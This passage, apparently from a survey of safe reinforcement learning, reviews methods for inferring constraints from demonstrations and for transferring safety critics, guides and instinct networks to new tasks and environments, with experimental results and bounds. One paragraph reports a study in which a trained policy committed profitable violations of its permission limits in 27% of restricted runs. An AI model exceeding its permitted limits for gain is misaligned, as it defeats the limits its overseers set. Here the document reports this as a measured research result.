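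One step of the proof gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are needed for the learned constraint to permit the expert's own behaviour in all but a fraction ε of new tasks. With N candidate constraints and a probability δ of error, about ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) tasks are enough, which is about 530 for 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A sharper calculation, using the fact that the chosen constraint fits every demonstration, reduces the number to about 94. The guarantee concerns the average over tasks, so a rare task could still be very unsafe.

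### Recovering the walls of a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task method on a simulated four-legged robot, using 20 demonstrations and averaging over three runs. One constraint kept the robot on one side of a line, and the other limited its speed. After ten rounds, the learned line matched the true one to three decimal places, and the robot earned about 72 more reward than the expert and incurred about 134 less cost. The learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the robot earned about 47 more reward than the expert but incurred about 22 more cost. These tests were relatively easy because the form of the constraint, a linear function of position or speed, was given in advance.

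The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a penalty that the learner never saw. A constraint network trained on demonstrations for one goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their outputs also failed, probably because a passage that leads to only one goal looks forbidden in the demonstrations for the other nine.

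A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze, and the learned policies matched the experts' rewards and violations. This is good evidence that training on several tasks removes false constraints. But testing used the same ten goals as training, and ten tasks are far too few for the statistical guarantee to be informative about an eleventh.

### Treating mixtures of safe behaviour as safe

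The game requires the reward for every demonstration, which is rarely known when people give the demonstrations. Two drivers, for example, may obey the same rules but weigh speed and comfort differently. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes CoCoRL, a method that does not need the rewards. It requires only that the demonstrations are safe and that the same limits apply to all of them.

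CoCoRL summarises each demonstrated policy by its expected discounted totals of features such as speed or time spent too close to another car. It assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. If one policy has a cost of 2 and another has a cost of 6, tossing a coin to choose between them before each episode gives an average cost of 4. A mixture's cost is never higher than the highest cost among its policies, so a mixture of safe policies is also safe.

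CoCoRL therefore permits any policy whose feature totals match those of some mixture of demonstrations. The permitted totals form a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the demonstrated totals. A standard algorithm turns the faces of the hull into cost limits, and an ordinary constrained learning method can maximise a new reward within those limits.

Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull is certain to be safe, because the true limits might coincide with the hull's faces. CoCoRL therefore also forbids some harmless behaviour. If speed is the only feature and the demonstrators average between 40 and 60 km/h, a policy that averages 35 km/h is not allowed. Optimal demonstrations for more varied rewards expand the hull until, in the limit, the restriction no longer reduces reward. However, the number of corners the demonstrations may have to cover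 grows quickly with the number of features.

The choice of features also matters. Suppose that half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If the only feature is the car's sideways position, the average position leads straight into the obstacle. A weighted sum of positions can't represent a collision, so the designer has to add a feature that counts collisions, which requires some prior idea of what could be dangerous.

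Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could enter ten of the cells. They repeated each test 100 times. CoCoRL's policies were safe, and their returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew, both when rewards came from the original distribution and when the goals were new. Three methods that learned a reward or penalty from the demonstrations all produced unsafe policies.

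In a third test, the agent learned in a grid where 20% of its actions were random and then moved to one without randomness. CoCoRL remained safe. Replaying the best demonstrated policy had worked as well as CoCoRL in the first two tests, but it was now unsafe because the same actions led to different feature totals. CoCoRL's limits apply to the totals themselves, so they stay valid if the true costs and limits are unchanged. But a new environment may contain no policy that meets CoCoRL's limits.

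The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way junction. In one experiment, the car learned its limits from left and right turns and then had to go straight. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then faced very aggressive ones. CoCoRL was safe throughout, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. Some of its safety came from a fallback controller, used when the optimiser could not find a policy within the limits, which kept the car still before the junction and earned no reward.

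Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay past behaviour and may do very badly on a new task. The car in the junction experiment learned to go straight without a demonstration of it, which partly answers the objection. Whether the hull contains a policy for the new task still depends on how varied the demonstrations are.

### Constraints that are too lenient or too strict

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, applied a constraint learned on one task to another and measured the result. Their method splits the range of each feature according to where the demonstrations cluster, until a few boxes enclose the data. Anything outside the boxes has a cost of 1. The features are the robot's speed, its acceleration, and 16 readings of its distance from hazards.

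They used Safety Gym's point and car robots on its goal-reaching task (Goal) and its box-pushing task (Push). The table gives averages over ten trials, with the cost measured by the true constraint.

| Robot | Constraint learned on | Tested on | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Point | Goal | Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point | Push | Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point | Push | Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
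| Point | Goal | Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Car | Goal | Goal | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Car | Push | Goal | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Car | Push | Push | 0.5 | 24.6 |
| Car | Goal | Push | 0.7 | 48.7 |

The constraints inferred from Goal were too lenient for Push, where they roughly doubled the cost. Those from Push were too strict for Goal, where the cost fell but almost all the reward disappeared. The Push demonstrations were poor because even the expert, trained with the true constraint, hardly managed the task. This may have exaggerated the difference between the tasks.

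Moving a constraint between robots on the same task worked better, though not always well. With the car's constraint, the point robot earned a reward of 12.2 on Goal, close to its usual 13.9, but its cost rose to 41.0. The car earned only 4.9 with the point robot's constraint, versus 15.1 with its own.

Baert and colleagues justify their boxes with CoCoRL's argument about mixtures, claiming that a union of boxes is convex, which is not true in general. If two boxes form an L, for example, part of the straight line between the ends of the L lies outside both boxes. CoCoRL's guarantee therefore does not apply to their method.

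An advantage of the boxes is that people can read the resulting rules. When Baert and colleagues applied the method to recordings of drivers on German motorways, one rule in effect required the car to move left whenever the lane beside it was clear for a long way in both directions. They call this rule debatable. It probably reflects a habit of the recorded drivers, which the method could not distinguish from a safety rule.

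They also discard rules that the agent rarely breaks while it learns, since a rule that never limits the agent's reward is unlikely to explain the expert's behaviour. This simplifies the constraint for the current task, but the agent might need one of the discarded rules in the next task.

People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) proposes learning constraints from human preferences, which requires less data. The usual statistical model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, underestimates risk in this setting because safety costs are skewed by rare but very large values.

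### A correction to the reward or a separate constraint

Inference can produce either a cost function, which stays separate from the reward, or a correction Δr, which the agent adds to the reward so that an ordinary learning algorithm reproduces the expert's behaviour.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue for the correction. In the game of Kim and colleagues, the cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc. If the set of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each candidate, the method can learn the product directly, without a separate multiplier. Constraint inference then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Hugessen and colleagues report that this simpler method matches or outperforms earlier ones on a set of continuous control benchmarks.

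Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the correction is easier to learn. Ignoring some constants, their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for a separate constraint than for the correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, though the real difference may be smaller because both figures are upper bounds. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, because the constraint has to forbid those actions.

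The disadvantage of the correction appears when something changes. For a single expert in one source environment with finitely many states and actions, Yue and colleagues reach three conclusions:

- A transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the source and target environments share.
- It also leads to a nearly optimal policy if the dynamics and rewards of the two environments are similar enough.
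- A transferred correction has no such safety guarantee, because a difference in rewards or dynamics can cancel it out.

In the ledge example, subtracting 3 from the reward for leaving safe ground fully explains why the expert stays there in Task A, but the new reward in Task B outweighs that penalty, so an agent would leave. A separate cost of 1 for leaving, with a cost limit of zero, forbids leaving in both tasks.

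Lindner and colleagues show that sometimes no single correction to the rewards works for two tasks. In their example, the agent may take each of two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them with equal probability. This policy is optimal only if the corrected rewards are equal. In the first task, both actions earn the same reward, so their corrections must be equal. In the second, action 2 earns 1 more than action 1, so it needs an extra penalty of 1.

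Kim and colleagues reply that this result does not apply to their method because the method scales the constraint separately for each task. With a cost on action 2, a multiplier near zero suits the first task and a larger one suits the second. But a third task, in which action 1 earns 1 more, would require a penalty on action 1, and multiplying a cost on action 2 by a positive number cannot produce one. The example has two limits, so an agent that must obey both in every task needs two cost functions.

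These results are consistent with the equivalence found by Hugessen and colleagues, which concerns inference for a given reward. They also suggest, as a compromise, keeping the learned cost positive so that it can only discourage actions, and training it towards zero on the expert's states. An agent could then use this cost in a new task and learn a new multiplier for it, although it might break the constraint while learning.

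### Safety and reward in one value

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses no explicit constraint. Its method, SafeQIL, uses a classifier to estimate the probability p that a state belongs to the demonstrations. The higher p is, the more the state's Q-values depend on task reward. In states unlike those in the demonstrations, the agent receives a penalty of size −ln p, which is about 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. The method also discourages Q-values in these states from exceeding an estimate taken from a similar demonstrated state. The agent can therefore still learn to return from unfamiliar states to familiar ones.

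People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, and no demonstration incurred any cost. The table shows averages over three runs for SafeQIL and for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that ignored safety.

| Task | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC reward | SAC cost | Human reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 5.3 | 34 | 27.5 | 49 | 11.4 |
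| Point robot, drive in a circle | 27.1 | 29 | 58.8 | 392 | 24.3 |
| Car, press buttons | −3.8 | 70 | 19.5 | 299 | 14.1 |
| Car, push a box | −0.6 | 57 | 1.5 | 245 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by between 30% and 93%, but it also reduced the reward by at least half in every task. In the first task, the cost fell by 30% and the reward by about four fifths. In three of the four tasks, the human demonstrators earned more reward than SafeQIL without incurring any cost, so acting safely did not require losing so much reward.

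Other methods sometimes balanced reward and cost better than SafeQIL. In the circle task, a method that learns a probability distribution over constraints had a cost of only 5.5 with nearly the same reward as SafeQIL. In the button-pressing task, it halved SafeQIL's cost, but its reward fell to −14.1. Papadopoulos and Vouros claim that in the first task only SafeQIL improved on SAC's cost while keeping a positive reward. Their results contradict this, since a method that only imitates the demonstrations had a cost of 45 and a reward of 7.2, though its cost varied widely between runs.

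Papadopoulos and Vouros trained a separate agent for each task, using different demonstrations. SafeQIL's Q-values combine the task reward with a penalty for unfamiliar states, so they would change under a new reward, as would any values that combine reward and penalty. The classifier does not include the reward, but it would flag a safe route to a new goal as potentially unsafe if no demonstrator had taken it.

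## Reusing safety knowledge for a new task in the same environment

An agent can also learn about danger directly, before it starts its real task. If a robot can fall harmlessly in a simulator, it can learn there which actions lead to a fall and store that knowledge separately from any task reward. In the ledge example, an agent could learn in Task A that leaving safe ground leads to a fall, and then stay on safe ground in Task B, where a modest penalty would not have stopped it from leaving. For this to work, the stored knowledge must constrain a policy that is optimizing a different reward, and it must be accurate in the states that policy visits.

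### A safety critic learned in advance

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, stores a safety critic. The designer supplies only a test for failure, such as whether a robot has fallen, and the critic learns the discounted probability of failure from the Bellman equation given earlier.

During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable. It alternates between two kinds of practice:

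1. It learns the task with SAC, which rewards varied behaviour and so leads the agent into many kinds of state, including unsafe ones.
2. It runs a few episodes in which the current critic blocks risky actions, and trains the critic on these episodes. Among the permitted actions it prefers those just under the risk limit, because they show most clearly where the boundary lies.

Training on restrained behaviour keeps the critic from becoming too pessimistic, because reckless actions no longer follow careful ones in its data. Srinivasan and colleagues collect episodes with the restrained policy, but they calculate each training target as if the unrestrained policy chose the next action, so some pessimism can remain. They calculate targets this way because an early critic rates almost everything as dangerous and would reject most safe actions.

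The critic restrains the agent by masking actions whose estimated risk is over a limit. Suppose the policy would choose three actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the critic scores their risk at 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. With a limit of 0.1, the mask removes the third action and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75. If every action is over the limit, the agent takes the least risky one. In the experiments, these least risky actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much further reward in that episode.

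When the new task arrives, the agent starts from its pre-trained policy and learns from the new reward, with the mask still in place. This is the fine-tuning phase. The policy's objective also gains the term

ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a)),

where ε is the risk limit and ν is a Lagrange multiplier. This term teaches the policy to propose actions that the mask will accept. In a penalty method, a multiplier that is too small for the new task lets the agent fail. Here it mainly wastes proposals, because the mask still blocks the risky ones.

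Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety discount of 0.7 and a limit of 0.1 in most experiments, so an action that is certain to lead to a fall seven steps later scores only 0.08 and is allowed. They tuned both numbers during pre-training because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

### Results for navigation, walking and handling a cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments and reported failures mostly as rates, with running totals in graphs.

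In the navigation environment, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads to the goal, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements. A longer route avoids the pits. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%. The risk limit also controlled which route the agent took: the longer one at a limit of 0.05 and the bridge at 0.2.

A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. While learning, it fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. Both methods had the same pre-training, so most of the improvement probably came from SQRL's safety critic.

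In the hardest environment, a five-fingered robot hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it one and a half times as far. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed better on the task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this gap in performance to SQRL being too cautious.

Two further tests changed the dynamics as well. One raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25% and kept the speed at 0.3 metres per second. The other randomised the friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. The paper reports that SQRL still learned safely, but gives no failure rates for either test.

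The walking and cube tasks extended what the robot had already practised. A faster walk and a larger turn probably involve many of the same states as the original tasks, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks that take the robot into states it hasn't encountered.

### A guide that takes over

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) store a complete policy, called the guide. They train it in a controlled environment that signals costs but gives no reward for the eventual task. The guide earns a reward for the distance it moves at each step, subject to a cost limit, so it learns to explore widely without exceeding the limit. A guide trained only to vary its actions was also safe, but it covered less ground, and agents that learned with its help needed more training.

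A new policy, the student, then learns the real task. The student starts each episode in control, but if it incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also gets a bonus for choosing actions the guide would likely choose, and a Lagrange multiplier on cost sets the size of the bonus. As a result, the student imitates the guide closely while its own behavior is unsafe, and is freer to pursue the task as it becomes safer. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a similar fading bonus to lane changing in autonomous driving.

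The guide takes over only after a first violation. This is reasonable if each episode allows a limited number of minor violations, but on the ledge the first violation is the fall, so the guide would take over too late to prevent it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays within the cost limit in the new task if the available actions are the same, the new limit is at least as high as the old one, and anything the guide cannot observe makes no difference to expected cost. In their experiments, the guide cannot see the goal, which is harmless because the goal's position does not affect the cost of touching a hazard. The theorem covers only the guide acting alone, not the student or episodes that the two share.

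The experiments used three Safety Gym environments, with ten runs each and limits of 5, 8 and 25 on the cost of an episode. In the easiest environment, a point robot faced one fixed hazard. In the hardest, it faced eight hazards and a vase in random positions. Only two methods stayed safe throughout training: guided exploration and EGPO, whose expert had already learned the target task. The student trained with guided exploration was eventually safe on its own, but EGPO's final policies were unsafe without their expert.

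Two ablations show why the agent needs both policies. The student broke the limit early in training when it collected all the data. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student did not learn a safe and optimal policy. Handing control from the guide to the student on a fixed schedule also failed in the two harder environments.

Starting the student from a pre-trained policy, instead of keeping a separate guide, helped little and sometimes did harm. The exception was CPO in the easiest environment, where pre-training greatly improved the final policy. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, also found that transfer depended heavily on the environment and the algorithm. On its robot-arm reaching task, all but one method exceeded the cost limit after transfer, perhaps because policies first trained without constraints adapted poorly to them.

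### Intervening before the failure

Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid the late handover by combining a critic with a backup policy. Before the task begins, their agent uses existing data to learn where violations are likely. During the task, one policy pursues reward alone, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Their method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher in simulation, and 3 times higher on a physical robot, than that of five methods that trained one policy for both reward and safety.

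Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, extend this arrangement to an agent that must learn to reach many goals. They train a safety policy in simulation without showing it any goals, then freeze it. Its critics estimate how many steps the policy would need to return to a stable region and how close it would come to failure on the way. If either estimate looks bad, the safety policy takes control. They test this on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone, where even doing nothing leads to failure, and report very few mistakes.

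Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, blend two actions instead of switching between them. Their "instinct" is a network that receives the current state and the action that the task policy proposes. It returns an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The robot then carries out

m × (proposed action) + (1 − m) × (instinctive action).

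Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals with no hazards present. They then froze that policy, added 24 hazards and trained the instinct, which received the reward

(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15,

where r is the reward for progress towards the goal, and h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The instinct earns more when m is high, so it has a reason not to interfere needlessly. A robot that makes progress through a hazard turns a small reward into a large penalty. But r is negative when the robot moves away from the goal, so entering a hazard while retreating turns a small loss into a large reward, which is surely unintended.

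The frozen instinct then protected new, untrained policies in a button-pressing task and a box-pushing task. Across ten runs of the button task, the median was 608 collisions in about 64,500 episodes per run, or fewer than one per 100 episodes. Policies without an instinct, including one pre-trained to avoid hazards, collided far more often. The protected robot moved more cautiously and earned slightly less reward. In the box task, it avoided nearly all collisions and did about as well as the others. Grbic and Risi assume that the same states are hazardous in every task and that hazards always look the same to the robot's sensors. Their experiments met these assumptions, although the hazards were in new positions.

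### Safety as information for the policy

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* stores safety knowledge in a network that estimates, for each state, the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state in 1 to 4 steps, 5 to 8 steps, and so on, up to 80 steps in the Safety Gym tests. The policy receives these probabilities as part of its description of the state and has to learn how to use them. The network does not block any actions itself.

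The training label for each state in a past episode is the number of steps until the agent entered a hazard. If the agent entered one at step 50, the state at step 40 gets the label 10. If it never entered one, every state gets the maximum label. The data come from many recent policies, which makes the prediction less specific to any one of them. In an ablation, this worked better than using data from the current policy alone. A single estimate of the current policy's risk did not help at all, because the algorithm, CPO, already had a cost critic that provided that information.

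To test transfer, the researchers trained the network on a button-pressing task and moved it to a goal-reaching task, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. They gave both tasks the same sensor format so that the network could read either. The comparisons for CPO came out as follows:

| Safety network | Result on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | Slowest learning |
| Transferred and frozen | Faster learning, and costs reach the limit sooner |
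| Trained from scratch on the new task | Better final performance than with the frozen network |
| Transferred and trained further | Final performance similar to training from scratch, but costs reach the limit sooner |

The paper plots these transfer results without stating figures. Its figures for learning from scratch indicate how useful the information is. On the goal task, the network raised CPO's average return from 6.3 to 11.6 and reduced its cost from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps, so it affected reward much more than safety. Averaged over training, these costs are about 16 and 15 per 1,000-step episode, so CPO exceeded the limit of 10 with or without the network.

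The frozen network probably fell short because the two tasks have different dangers. In the button task, the agent is penalized for pressing the wrong button or touching moving obstacles, and the goal task has neither. By the definitions used here, the tasks differ in their failure states as well as their rewards.

The prediction also misses dangers beyond its 80-step horizon. The researchers acknowledge that the start of a long one-way track looks safe if the unsafe state at the end is far enough away. On a one-way ledge of 100 steps, the agent would be unable to avoid falling from the first step, but the prediction could not detect the fall until 20 steps later.

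### States that the old task never reached

A new task can take the agent to places where it collected little or no data during the old one. Suppose there is a second ledge at the far end of the safe ground, and the agent never went there in Task A. A neural network will still produce a risk score for stepping onto that ledge, but without any data from there.

Small gaps in what the critic has learned can cause frequent failures. If a new policy spends 25 steps of each episode in unfamiliar states, and at each of those steps has a 2% chance of taking a fatal action that the critic wrongly classifies as safe, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40% per episode, even if the critic is perfect everywhere else. Learning can make this worse, because maximising reward steers the policy towards any high-reward action that the critic has wrongly classified as safe.

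Each method has some defence against this problem, but none removes it:

| Method | How it widens or updates its data | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Varied actions in pre-training, with extra tests near the risk limit | States that only the new task makes worth visiting |
| Yang and colleagues | A reward that makes the guide roam widely | States where the student hands over control but the guide has never been |
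| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | A simulator that can start the robot in any state | Differences between the simulator and the real robot |
| Grbic and Risi | Practice with a policy that heads straight through hazards | Hazards that look different |
| *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* | Data from many policies, and further training on the new task | Unfamiliar states at the start of the new task |

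Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also describe how a network can misjudge the boundary of safety. Their first critic estimated the number of steps needed to return to a stable region. That number is finite in any state from which the robot can recover, and infinite once failure is certain. A neural network's output changes smoothly and cannot reproduce this jump, so the network tends to extend its low estimates into states where failure is certain. They therefore added a critic based on a continuous measure of closeness to failure. This helps if nearby states are similarly dangerous, but some are not, such as two positions a centimetre apart on either side of a cliff edge.

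When tasks differ in more than their reward, safety may transfer only in part. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained a policy to respect limits on its permissions in one kind of work, Validation, and tested it in another, Allocation, which had a different objective and different operations. The policy committed profitable violations in 17 of 62 restricted runs (27.4%), compared with 28 (45.2%) for a policy trained only to do the work. The training reduced violations in the new work but left the policy far from reliably safe.

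### Guarantees when the critic is wrong

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure below the limit ε. The proof needs four assumptions, which they do not claim hold in their experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state-action pair that the agent has experienced.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning.
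- Any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above ε.
- Every state that is not a failure has an action that can lead to another such state.

The first two assumptions rule out the coverage problem. The last is stronger than it looks. In a deterministic environment, it means that the agent can always take one more safe step, so there are no doomed states. This assumption fails at the last position on the ledge, and for a robot that has tipped too far to recover.

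The assumption about direct failures is slightly too weak for the proof because it leaves out the safety discount. Suppose the discount is 0.7 and the limit, ε, is 0.1. An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure scores 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 if the pre-trained policy would behave safely afterwards, so it is within the limit. But a new policy that kept repeating the action would have a discounted failure probability of about 0.22, more than twice the limit. To rule this out, the chance of direct failure has to exceed ε divided by the discount, which is about 14% here.

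Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, include the critic's error in the guarantee instead of assuming that there is none. Their critic deliberately overestimates danger. Training raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions that appear in the data, so actions without data end up looking riskier. After each update, with high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

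χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The terms have the following meanings:

- χ is the failure probability that the designer allows.
- ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. It shrinks as the agent collects more data.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the safety advantage, which is how much an action changes the risk of failure. A cautious critic has a positive Δ, which lowers the bound.
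- The last term allows for the difference between the old policy and the new one. δ limits the size of each update, and ε_C is the largest average safety advantage of the new policy in any state.

This guarantee holds even if the critic is inaccurate, but the bound can become too loose to be useful. If the critic underestimates the advantage by an average of 0.01, the bound rises by 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and by 1 at γ = 0.99. Because the bound is on a probability, it is uninformative above 1. The last term can also make the bound too loose, since with δ and ε_C both at 0.01, it is about 0.13 at γ = 0.9 and about 14 at γ = 0.99. The designer also can't calculate Δ without knowing the true risks.

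The deliberate caution is also limited, because training raises the scores of unfamiliar actions only in states that are already in the data. In a state that the agent has never visited, the critic is not guaranteed to overestimate the danger. The theorem assumes that the agent keeps training its critic as it learns, so it doesn't cover a critic frozen before a new task.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do keep updating their critic, and report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods in five simulated domains. However, the critic's caution can reduce reward. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* tested their method in Safety Gym and found that it kept safety costs lower than a less restrictive alternative but did worse at the tasks.

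Another way to deal with unfamiliar states is to train several critics and act on the more pessimistic estimates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot and reports fewer catastrophic failures when noise, pushes or new terrain disturb it. Critics that start from different random weights often disagree where they have little data, and the agent can use that disagreement as a warning. But they can still make the same mistake, especially if they learned from the same episodes.

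## Reusing safety knowledge in a changed environment

Disagreement between critics can indicate that a state is unfamiliar to an agent, but it may not reveal that the environment has changed. In states the agent knows well, all its critics may still give the same outdated estimate. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within about 29 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If rain halves its braking, it needs about 57 metres. At that speed and 40 metres from a wall, the car can still avoid a crash on the dry road, but on the wet road it is in a doomed state.

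### What stays valid

When an environment's dynamics change, for example when rain makes a road slippery, an agent can keep its local penalties but has to relearn its long-run safety values. A local penalty, such as 10 for touching a wall, applies to a single event regardless of how the agent got there. A long-run safety value predicts whether that event will happen, so it depends on all the transitions leading up to it.

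A penalty can still apply to the right action but become too small when the environment changes. In Task A, with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 for falling keeps the agent on safe ground if the ledge is three steps long, because the penalty only needs to exceed 3.7. If the ledge grows to ten steps, the threshold rises to 18.7. An agent that kept its old values would happen to stay safe, while one that relearned them correctly would walk off. Giving falling a cost of 1 and setting the cost limit to zero forbids walking off at either length.

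The choice of which event to penalise also matters. If someone builds a bridge from the end of the ledge to firm ground, a penalty for falling is still correct, but a penalty for leaving safe ground now discourages the agent from taking a safe route.

Different changes affect the two kinds of knowledge differently:

| What changes | Penalty for touching a wall | Long-run safety value |
|---|---|---|
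| Dynamics, such as a slippery floor | Still valid | The agent has to relearn it |
| Position of the walls | Valid if the agent senses walls, wrong if it has memorised where they are | The same applies, if the agent can sense far enough ahead |
| The robot's body | Valid if the rule doesn't refer to the old body | The agent has to relearn it |
| Sensors | Valid if the agent can still detect contact | The risk is the same, but the agent has to translate the new readings |

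The domain prior of Karimpanal and colleagues encoded positions, so it did badly when most of the obstacles shifted by two cells.

### How far a safety value can shift

A small change in the dynamics can have a large effect on long-run risk. For a fixed policy, the discounted probability of failure V(s) is 1 in a failure state and γE[V(s′)] in any other state.

Suppose that the next-state probabilities change by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. With δ = 0.01, nothing that could happen on the next step becomes more than one percentage point more or less likely. The change in the safety value is then

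V_new(s) − V_old(s) = γE_new[V_new(s′) − V_old(s′)] + γ(E_new[V_old(s′)] − E_old[V_old(s′)]).

The first term is the discounted change in value at the next state. The second is the effect of the new probabilities on this step, and it is at most γδ because V_old is always between 0 and 1. If D is the largest change in any state, then D ≤ γD + γδ, which gives

D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. The second bound is useless because an action with almost no risk could become almost certain to fail and still satisfy it.

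This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result about the errors that come from using an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof overestimates how these errors accumulate. It adds a new error of δ at every step, and the total eventually exceeds the whole probability. They instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. For a safety value between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

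D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ + γδ),

which is 0.083 at γ = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99.

No tighter bound is possible if only δ is known about the change. Suppose a robot can stand on a dry floor forever, but on a waxed floor it has a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each step. Waxing the floor raises its discounted risk from 0 to exactly 0.083 or 0.50, depending on γ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how agents learn their models, not from a tighter analysis.

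The bound is tighter if the change affects only part of the environment. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* adds up the one-step errors along the path that the policy takes. If the robot spends at most five steps of each episode on the waxed floor, its risk can change by at most 0.05, even at γ = 0.99.

Total variation is a poor measure of change for deterministic robots. A slightly heavier robot may end each step a millimetre from where it did before. Since that is a different state, δ is 1 and the bound allows almost any change in risk, even though the robot may be just as safe.

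Reusing a policy can lead to a larger error than reusing a value. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the old environment can fall short of the best policy for the new one by up to twice the bound on value error, because values from the old environment may overestimate the first policy and underestimate the second. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the policy that was safest in the old environment could therefore carry up to 0.17 more risk than the safest policy in the new one.

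### Environments that look the same

An agent in a new environment usually doesn't know δ. It has to find out what has changed, and sometimes it can't do so safely.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal only by crossing a bridge it has never used. In one environment the bridge holds, and in another it collapses. Everything else is identical, including how the bridge looks from the bank. Until the robot steps onto the bridge, it observes the same things in both environments, so the probability x that it ever steps on is the same in both. It reaches the goal in the first environment with probability at most x, and it fails in the second with probability at least x. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time where the bridge holds will therefore fail at least 95% of the time where it collapses.

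A better learning algorithm cannot avoid this, and a larger penalty only lowers x, which makes the robot safer in one environment and less successful in the other. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

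Plaut and colleagues group the possible solutions by whether they assume that the agent can recover from any error, has prior knowledge, or can get outside help. A safety critic from an old environment is a form of prior knowledge, but it helps with the bridge only if there is reason to believe that this bridge resembles the old ones. They also point out that some guarantees compare an agent only with the best it could still do after its own mistakes. An agent that has ended up in "Hell" counts as successful by that standard, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

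In their own solution, the agent asks a mentor what to do whenever its state is unlike any it has seen before, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. They prove that, over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less often. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many steps if two numbers describe the state, and about four million times as many if ten do.

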